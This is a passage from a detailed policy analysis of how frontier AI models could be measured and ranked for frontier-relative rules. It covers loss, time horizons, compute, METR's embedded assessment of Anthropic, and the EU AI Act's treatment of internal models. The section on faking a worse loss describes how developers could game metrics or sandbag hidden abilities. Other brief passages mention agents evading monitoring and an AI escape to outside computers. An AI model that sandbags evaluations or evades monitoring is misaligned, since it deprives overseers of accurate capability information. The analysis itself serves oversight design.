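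For models that both groups have measured, the results agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that a model's ability on the index, *a*, explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of its horizon, and that the horizon in minutes was roughly exp(3.69*a* − 4.58). For GPT-5, with an ability of 2.65, the formula gives about three hours, while METR's direct estimate was a little over two. The two measures differ more on the speed of progress. Epoch AI found a 90 percent acceleration in its index, starting in April 2024, but only a 40 percent acceleration in METR's horizons, starting in October 2024.

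The method stops working when models can do nearly everything in the task set, because the fit relies on failures to locate the point where the chance of success falls to half. Suppose the ten longest tasks each take a person 16 hours and *k* is 1. A model that solves eight of them has an estimated horizon of about 42 hours, and one that solves nine has an estimated horizon of 73 hours. Both estimates are far longer than any task in the set, and they depend heavily on *k*. If *k* were 0.6, solving eight would give 79 hours.

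In February 2026, METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 98 hours, and warned that its tasks were nearly saturated. Longer tasks would help, but a person has to do each one first so that it can be timed, which is slow and expensive when a task takes two months. METR can still establish that a model is above some level, which is enough to check it against a fixed threshold but not to tell which of two leading models is ahead.

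### Training compute

Training compute can be measured without testing the model. Regulators chose it partly because bigger training runs had, for years, predictably produced better models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, noted that the new laws relied heavily on the assumption that this would continue.

A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, for a total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any given token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of Llama's total. Yet DeepSeek-V3 scores 133 in Epoch AI's data and Llama scores 129, and their releases were only five months apart.

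Ranking models by compute can also put a weaker model first. Grok 3 was the first model on the market to pass 10²⁶ operations, so it would have topped such a ranking in early 2025. But it scores 139 on the index, while OpenAI's o1, which was already on sale, scores 143, and their intervals don't overlap.

Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations, so it is hard to treat such cases as exceptions. A low enough compute threshold is still a good way to find developers who might have a leading model, but compute is not a reliable basis for ranking the models they build.

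### Predicting the next token

Pretraining loss measures the result of the first stage of training instead of the resources that went into it. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. To test it, researchers give it text that it hasn't seen and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens,

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

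and perplexity = exp(loss). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate": the model sees the first three words, and its score depends on the probability it gave to "chocolate". If three tokens in a row get probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4, the loss is almost exactly 1 and the perplexity is 2.7. The model is then about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely options. Lower is better.

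OpenAI had tracked this number privately since at least 2019. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist published the results for models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data, and that most other techniques put that intelligence to use. He wants developers to use perplexity as a basis for comparing their models and setting shared safety standards.

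The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open problems in mathematics. This means that the geometric mean probability the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37 to 47 percent. Nobody could have predicted from that small change alone that the later models would solve open problems. Pachocki acknowledges that this is a general weakness of using loss as a basis for limits.

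Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a concrete milestone. He lists four problems with this himself: companies' figures are hard to compare, loss is only distantly related to the tests that guide safety decisions, it doesn't capture progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

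### Whether progress sped up in 2026

Two days later, METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It found that loss had fallen by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4o's loss of about 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years at the old rate, but takes eleven months at the new one.

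OpenAI's own history may explain much of this apparent sevenfold speed-up in AI progress. The forum user gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), points out that the company had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining. The change in slope coincides with a model that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied a backlog of improvements and used computing power it already had. gw treats this as the default explanation, though not a certain one, and it fits the flat stretch before 2026 well.

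The measurements may also be flawed. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for that. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

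Mowshowitz also points out the oddest feature of the chart, which is how little the loss changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The two models were released almost three years apart and score 126 and 153 on Epoch AI's index. Someone tracking the frontier by loss would have missed almost all of that 27-point rise.

### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered with the company's loss curve and counterexamples. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the figures. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. The effect is larger for OpenAI's models. The table adds their perplexity and scores on Epoch AI's index, rounded to the nearest half point.

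| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 | 137.5 |

GPT-4.5 clearly has the best loss of the four models, but it comes third on both indexes, about ten points or more behind o3. Anthropic's internal tests can't be the reason for the mismatch, because Epoch AI's public index gives the same order.

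The difference comes from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. In this stage, o1 and o3 learned to reason at length before answering. Kaplan stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it doesn't capture this improvement. He adds that a developer can shift the measured loss by changing how it arranges training or formats the test. A limit on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which in his view "may be a more dangerous path". Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

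On 5 December, METR offered a related explanation for why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two capability indices did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing many tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas a benchmark usually lets the model work through a long answer, so a model could get much better at single predictions without a matching gain on benchmarks. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

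Kaplan's examples show that loss can miss a great deal, but he chose them to make that point. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much it misses on average. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the loss of the base model behind each, and fitted Epoch AI's index score to loss and release date. Scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models as a group. So about half of the progress (52 percent, with an interval from 35 to 75) came from something other than lower loss.

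If that holds for the leading closed models, capping loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that it may not hold, especially once a cap gives companies a reason to put all their effort into later training. Ivanov got much the same result with web text and with a mixture of other writing as with code. This counts against one criticism of OpenAI's chart, that measuring loss on code favours recent models because they train on more code.

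### How to fake a worse loss

If a rule limited how low a model's loss could be, a developer would want its model to look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how easy that could be. A model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z could still be extremely capable. But if one of those tokens appears in the test, the model's loss is infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

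A developer could do this less conspicuously. Suppose one test token in a thousand contains a Z, and the model gives each of these a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ instead of 0.4. The model would be almost as useful, but each of these tokens would add about 114 to the total loss, raising the average by 0.114. A model with a true loss of 0.76 would then score 0.874, about the same as GPT-4.5, which is more than a year and a half older.

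An auditor who looked at the losses token by token would probably catch that. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes that have an innocent explanation. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, add data that happens to worsen the test score, or change the tokenizer. If one tokenizer splits a passage into 250 tokens and another into 200, two models that predict the passage equally well could report losses per token of 1.00 and 1.25. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes that problem, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind. The other changes have no simple fix, so the auditors would have to read the training code and data. They might also need to train the model further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden on purpose, which would be a form of sandbagging.

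OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code. Their curves can show whether each company is speeding up, but a loss of 0.80 at one company isn't comparable to a loss of 0.80 at the other. Larsen and colleagues think that a reasonable third party could build a shared test set fairly easily. The text would have to be new to every developer's models, and the third party would have to keep it secret, since a developer that trained on it could report a falsely low loss. If loss were scored per character, a shared set would make the companies' numbers comparable. It still wouldn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, so o3 would continue to rank below GPT-4.5.

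Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, which seems right if it comes with other limits. They expect people to notice flagrant cheating, and rules can improve after a first version. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the cap on loss held. If a company then broke the cap, or someone stole the methods, progress could jump almost to where it would have been without the cap. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, despite the cap.

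Kaplan proposes using several measures together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also proposes sharing the data with OpenAI and others. This is sensible for companies that trust one another, but if the measures are used in a rule, someone also has to decide what happens when they rank different models first.

### When the leader depends on the test

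In late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level at the top of Epoch AI's index, and their order on other tests depended on details that few lawmakers would think to specify.

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent on it, in a run verified by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. That run used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, with different software managing how the model receives information and acts. On the standard set-up, it scored 70.3 percent, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026).

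Using the standard set-up for every model treats them alike, but it may suit some better than others. If the aim is to measure what a model can do at its best, the 100 percent score is more informative, because it shows the model already had the ability. But comparing 100 with 79 would then be unfair, because Fable 5.2 should also get a set-up designed for it. A rule could require each model's best score under any set-up, within a fixed budget. Testers would then have to put equal effort into every developer's model.

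Tests of practical work produce different rankings. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but rates it poorly at software engineering.

Epoch AI also tested the leading models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65 percent in the October round, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe in *We tried to automate Epoch*. When Epoch tested their successors in November, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that they were the top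 two models on the index and that neither fully met the standard.

Hong, Burnham and Bye suggest that benchmarks and real work diverge because benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models for the tests. Epoch AI's tasks come from one small organisation, so they are hardly a general measure either. But two models that tie on the index are 17 points apart on these tasks, which is enough to change who has to comply. A rule based on these tasks, with a margin of 10 percentage points, would exclude GPT-6.2 Astra.

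## Who measures, and what they are allowed to see

Under a frontier-relative rule, someone has to run the same tests on every contending model, including those no outsider can buy, and give the companies that lose by the result a reason to trust it. No existing organisation can do all of this. Developers know the most about secret models, but they also stand to gain from the result. The European Union's AI Office has the strongest legal powers, but those powers barely extend to unreleased models.

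### Developers and public trackers

A developer can score its own model on the day training ends. It can also publish measurements that no outsider could make. Anthropic, for example, has reported how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

Small choices in such a report can make the company look better without anyone lying. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued, partly from a staff survey, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

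Public trackers are more independent but see less. Epoch AI can buy access to any model on sale, and anyone can check the scores it publishes. But the default method it describes for building trends uses release dates and counts only models that beat every earlier release, so it leaves out unreleased models. Epoch AI can therefore establish the public frontier, which is only a lower limit for the capability frontier. It also has ties to the industry, since OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of Epoch AI's hardest benchmarks, and had access to most of the problems.

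### Government testers

Governments can see some models before release, mostly with the developer's agreement. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models this way. Their staff can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and hacking, which few private evaluators have. But the developer chooses which model to submit and may hold back a better one. The institutes can certify that a model reached a certain score on their tests, but not that it is the developer's best.

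Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and require access to it, including to its source code. A provider that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office can evaluate a model only if documents haven't settled whether the provider is complying with the law, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, so it can't score every leading model each quarter. The AI Act also excludes models still in research or development, and a hidden leader would probably be one of those.

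### Evaluators inside the company

An ordinary outside test before release is short and depends heavily on the developer. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), its confidence in the capabilities it measured in OpenAI's GPT-5 also rested partly on the developer's answers to a checklist.

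An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to get such access. The team's six members use the company's offices, equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Amodei wants federal legislation to include embedded evaluators.

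Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told reporters that expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access. Repeatable tests are especially important for ranking companies, because an informative interview at one developer has no equivalent at another to compare it with.

| Measurer | Unreleased models it can see | Can it insist on access? | What it can certify |
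|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | all of its own | has it already | its own scores, unchecked |
| Epoch AI | almost none | no, but it can buy what is on sale | the public frontier |
| UK AI Security Institute, US CAISI | those that developers submit | no | that a submitted model is at least this good |
| EU AI Office | few, if any | yes, for the purposes in the Act | how good a model on the EU market is |
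| Embedded evaluator | its host's, as far as the host allows | no | what its host's records show |

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best test so far of how much an evaluator inside a company can establish. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year of one person's time in total. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly for data analysis.

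Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received, including benchmark scores for internal models, measurements from both stages of training, the compute used in each area and forecasts for a future model. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers this one of the most useful dates in the assessment because it puts a model the company never released on the same timeline as its released models.

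METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, so it could confirm what Anthropic's records showed about them, but not that the scores were right. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between capabilities and safety midway through. One METR team member had a conflict of interest because Anthropic had offered them a job, which they declined. A colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

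Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

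The benchmark evidence alone is weaker than the headline suggests. Scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted about equally well.

In informal polls on a different question, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher number, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which seems right because an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

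METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR derived a figure of 1.97 from the private data, so it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

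The public report therefore understated the acceleration, and the wording mattered because Anthropic's safety threshold is a doubling. METR still agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

### What Anthropic removed, and how readers know

Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's consent. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR used that right at the start of its assessment to disclose that most of its best evidence was missing.

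A table in the assessment lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR could not discuss key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", and that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

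This is much better than silent redaction, because readers can tell which conclusions they are taking on trust. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, similarly stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. For a review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report, so METR could see exactly what the public would miss.

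### The case for secrecy

Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the details could speed up its competitors, is partly a safety argument. If METR had published which research methods worked best and where the bottlenecks were, every developer could have used the information, and AI development would have accelerated further. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were also commercially sensitive.

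The risk of theft is another reason to limit what outsiders can see. Anthropic says malicious actors could use some of what it withholds, and every outsider with a copy is one more target. In 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to access public models, and later systematically probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation holding secrets from every leading developer would attract more determined attackers.

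These are good reasons to hide methods but weaker reasons to hide scores, which show how good a model is without showing how to build it. A month after the redactions, Kaplan published scores for unreleased models, so the company evidently thinks it can share them safely. Publishing scores still carries some risk, since a rival that learns it is ten points behind may cut corners to catch up.

The August risk report is the clearest argument against letting a company decide alone what to keep secret. If Anthropic had published its private remark that it had plausibly exceeded a factor of two, the public would have learned that the company might have crossed its own safety threshold, while rivals would have learned nothing about training models.

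Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He also backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants lawmakers to see the full assessment. They could then read the evidence without Anthropic handing it to its competitors, though a leak would be hard to reverse.

### Whether a secret finding can bind another company

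A frontier-relative rule uses facts about one company to set the duties of another. For example, suppose the four developers' models score 160, 155, 150 and 145, and the rule has a margin of 8. Developer C, at 150, has to comply only if the frontier is at 158 or below.

Suppose A's best model is secret, an evaluator reports that it scores 157, and a regulator therefore orders C to pay for an audit. C suspects that the model's true score is 160, in which case C would not have to pay. To challenge the order, C would have to show that A's model is better than the evaluator found, but only A and the evaluator have the evidence. A has no reason to help, since it has to comply either way.

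Courts have dealt with similar problems. The US government ordered a company called Ralls to give up its wind farm projects on national security grounds, and in 2014 an appeals court held that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. In ordinary commercial cases, judges often let outside lawyers and experts read a rival's trade secrets on condition that they don't reveal them to their client. C could likewise have an expert check A's test records and report only whether they support the score.

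That would work for a score an evaluator produced by a procedure fixed in advance, but much less well for a judgment such as METR's. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team was not unanimous. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who described the assessment as her colleagues' work, read it alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold. METR's formal review called this only plausible for the July models.

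METR's range for the speed of progress is also too wide to use in setting a threshold for other companies. Suppose a company's best model scored 150 six months ago, and the company used to gain 14 points a year. Its best model would now score about 159 if the company has since improved at 1.3 times that pace, 164 at twice the pace and 171 at three times. If rivals within 8 points of the best model have to comply, a rival at 155 has to comply under the lowest estimate but not under the other two.

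So a finding based on secret evidence can fairly impose an obligation on a third company if the finding is a test score that the company's expert can check. An estimate like METR's can inform a legislature, or a company's decisions about its own models, but it shouldn't determine a competitor's obligations.

### Why ranking rivals is harder than assessing one company

An evaluator examining a single company can adapt its questions to whatever records that company keeps, but ranking several companies' models requires the same measurements at each company, at about the same time and with equal effort.

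METR's own figures show how easily comparisons go wrong. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up on the index fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. If the second explanation is right, the index underrates Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'.

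Access also differs from company to company. METR's pilot in February and March 2026 included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which shows that one evaluator can work with several competitors at once. But the pilot assessed the danger from AI agents inside those companies rather than comparing their models' capabilities. METR's work at OpenAI has included a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, looked for weaknesses in how the company monitors its agents. Nobody could combine the results with eleven weeks of data from Anthropic to work out which company was ahead. The developers' published loss figures can't settle the question either, because each company measures loss on its own private code.

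A developer may also refuse to give evaluators access. One cooperative developer is enough to prove that the frontier is at least as high as its best model, but proving that no other model is higher requires access to every contender. If B, C and D cooperate and A refuses, the evaluator will name B as the leader, and the lower line will wrongly cover C.

A has more to lose than the others from being found out, because rivals would learn how far ahead it is and a rule might affect it most. But refusal doesn't prove that a company is ahead, since one that had fallen badly behind might also refuse, to keep investors from noticing.

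### Auditors under the White House Accord

Several of the main American contenders should soon have an outside auditor. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight but giving no dates. They agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force in December, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

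By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, announce a timetable for technical safety controls, and form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place for those controls. It should also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the framework into binding regulation. None of the promises with deadlines requires measuring how capable a model is, and each company hires its own auditor. Six auditors using six methods would not produce a ranking, but they could run a common test if someone gave them one.

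### A body that holds confidential scores

That someone could be a neutral body that collects results from every contender and keeps most of them confidential. The classified American testing process may already do part of this for hacking ability, but outsiders can't tell. To apply a frontier-relative rule, such a body would work roughly as follows:

1. It lists every developer with enough computing power to build a leading model. A list of companies already known for good models would miss a secret one.
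2. Each developer declares its finished models, the date on which training ended and the date on which most staff got access. A senior executive signs the declaration and is liable if it is false.
3. The body's inspectors, or auditors it has approved, run the same new tests on each developer's best models. They do this at the developer's site, so the weights never leave.
4. Every developer gets the same time and budget to adapt the set-up to its model, and its best result counts. Inspectors look for signs that the developer trained the model on the tests or held it back.
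5. The body puts the results on one scale, works out the uncertainty and calculates the frontier *F* and the line *F* − *d*.
6. It tells each developer privately what its own model scored and whether the rule applies. A developer that disagrees can appoint an expert, sworn to secrecy, to check the calculation and the leader's test records.

The body would never need to hold weights or training methods, so a thief could steal scores and test records but nothing that could be used to build a model. Using an intermediary also keeps competitors from exchanging scores directly, a practice that could raise antitrust problems. Choosing who runs the body is harder. A government agency could compel domestic companies to take part, but foreign companies might not trust it with their results. A non-profit such as METR could perhaps earn that trust, but it could not compel any company to take part.

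The body should publish the date, a general description of the tests, the number of models it counted and the names of any developers that refused. It should also publish the line, with its margin of error, because companies can't plan for a threshold they don't know. But anyone who knows the gap between the line and the top score can then work out the top score. If the line is 152 and the gap is 8, the top score is 160.

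Keeping the line secret would not fully hide the leader's score, because each developer would still learn whether it has to comply. Developer B, at 155, would have to comply and could infer that the frontier is at 163 or below, while Developer C, at 150, would be exempt and could infer that the frontier is above 158. If the two shared this information, they would know the leader's score to within five points. A developer could narrow the range further on its own by submitting several models of different strengths, so the body would have to limit each company to one or two entries a round. Publishing the line three months late would protect the leader better, but the public couldn't check in the meantime whether the body was applying the rule correctly.

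## Models used only inside the companies that built them

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET research centre on its workshop about automating AI research, found that companies often use new models to advance their own research before releasing them. So anyone who ranks only the models on sale will miss some of the best ones. On 4 December 2026, for example, no customer could use Anthropic's strongest model.

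### The size of the internal lead

Anthropic has published the clearest figures. The table compares its three unreleased models with Fable 5.2, the best Claude model on sale in early December, using scores from Anthropic's own capability index as 机器之心 lists them. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4.

| Month in 2026 | Unreleased model | Difference from Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| August | 175.8 | −3.6 |
| September | 181.8 | +2.4 |
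| November | 186.3 | +6.9 |

The September model's lead is too small to mean much, since the interval around each leading model's score on Epoch AI's similar index is about six points wide. The November lead is probably real. If Anthropic's scores were equally uncertain and their errors independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.5 points either way.

One way to convert a lead in points into months is to measure how long a released model took to catch up. Opus 5.5 passed the August model in September, about a month later. No released Claude model had reached the September model's 181.8 by 4 December, so that lead had already lasted more than two months. The other way is to divide the lead by the rate of progress. At the 29 points a year that dprkay cited as the trend for Anthropic's models, 6.9 points take just under three months. Epoch AI's 14 points a year would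 give about six months, but that figure covers the whole industry and uses a different scale.

OpenAI's lead is harder to estimate. Its unreleased November model has a pretraining loss of 0.732, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, its best released model. Cotra and Denain excluded the unreleased model when they fitted their trend lines, so their rates give an independent estimate of how long that improvement would take. A drop of 0.029 takes a little over two months at the 2026 rate, or 16 months at the rate from 2022 to early 2026. The shorter figure is the better guess because both models belong to the recent period. However, it measures only a lead in predicting text, and nobody outside OpenAI can convert that lead to index points, because models with the same loss have differed by more than 20 points after later training.

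The charts also don't show which company was ahead. Anthropic had no index score for OpenAI's unreleased model, and each company measures loss on its own code. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal set-up but OpenAI's in the set-up that customers get. This favors Claude, so Anthropic's score of 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra may be too low. Google has not published a comparable curve, though some readers of Anthropic's charts asked it to.

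Even a seven-point lead by an unreleased model can decide who has to comply with a frontier-relative rule. For example, a rule might cover every model within 8 points of the frontier on Anthropic's index. If only released models count, the frontier is Fable 5.2's 179.4 and the threshold is 171.4, so the rule covers Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If Anthropic's November model counts too, the threshold rises to 178.3 and the rule no longer covers either of them. OpenAI would then have no duties for its best product because of a model Anthropic hadn't released. It might still have duties for its own unreleased model, if anyone could score it.

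### Whether internal use is "placing on the market"

Most of a provider's duties under the EU AI Act begin when it places a model on the market. A provider does this when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A company that lets only its own employees use a model hasn't supplied it to anybody in the ordinary sense of the word.

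However, Recital 97, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, would exempt a company from the duties for its own model if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. This implies that the duties do apply when internal use is essential to a product, and the Commission took that view in its July 2025 guidelines. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, which a strict reader could take as cancelling the exemption for the models at issue here.

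Whether internal use qualifies therefore depends largely on what "essential" means. Suppose developer A sells a model that scores 160, and its engineers use a secret one that scores 166 to write the code for next year's product. The product will depend on that work, but A could have done it more slowly with the model it sells. Almost no internal use qualifies if "essential" means that the company had no alternative, but most serious internal use does if it means that the company relied on the model. A secret model that filters the answers of a live service is an easier case, since customers depend on it every day.

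The guidelines could also cover A's secret model by another route, because they treat everything a provider builds from one large pretraining run as the same model, whose lifecycle begins when the run starts. A's existing duties therefore extend to the secret model if it is a further-trained version of the one A sells. If it came from a new pretraining run, it is a new model, and its coverage again depends on the argument about "essential". People outside the company cannot tell which of these A has done.

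### The dispute over the research exemption

The AI Act excludes models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes any research, testing or development of a model before it reaches the market, and this second exclusion matters more here. The scope of these exclusions is in dispute in the Commission's 2026 inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic.

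The wording of the exclusion favors the companies. A developer that tests an unreleased model is testing before the model reaches the market, and the exclusion has no exception for tests that go badly or for unusually capable models. There is also a sound reason to exclude such testing, since a developer that needed a regulator's permission to run experiments might run fewer safety tests.

There are three arguments for coverage, some stronger than others. The first is that the exclusion doesn't extend to testing "in real world conditions", and a test that reaches somebody else's computers is no longer confined to a laboratory. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) counts unauthorised access to outside databases among the documented harms from frontier models. But the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which fits an accidental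 escape poorly.

A better argument starts from Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that may come from the "development" of those models as well as from their sale or use. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell such models, so they already have this duty. It is less clear that the duty covers a separate model they haven't released.

The strongest argument for reading the exclusion narrowly is that "research, testing or development activity regarding" a model describes probing it for flaws much better than having it write code all day. An engineer who has a model write code is using it as a tool, and the research, if any, is on some other model. On that reading, the exclusion would protect a developer's tests and experiments but not months of routine use by the whole staff. The companies could answer that all of this work feeds into developing the next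 model, which is also unreleased. A court would have to choose between these readings with little guidance from the Act, whose drafters were thinking mainly about products.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, goes somewhat further than the Act's text. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to protect a model against theft throughout its life and to run lighter evaluations at set points during development. But their main report to the AI Office, which covers the model's risks and safeguards, is due only when they place the model on the market, so they never owe one for a model that they never place there. The Code can therefore make developers more careful with an internal model without the AI Office learning how capable it is.

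### What California and New York require

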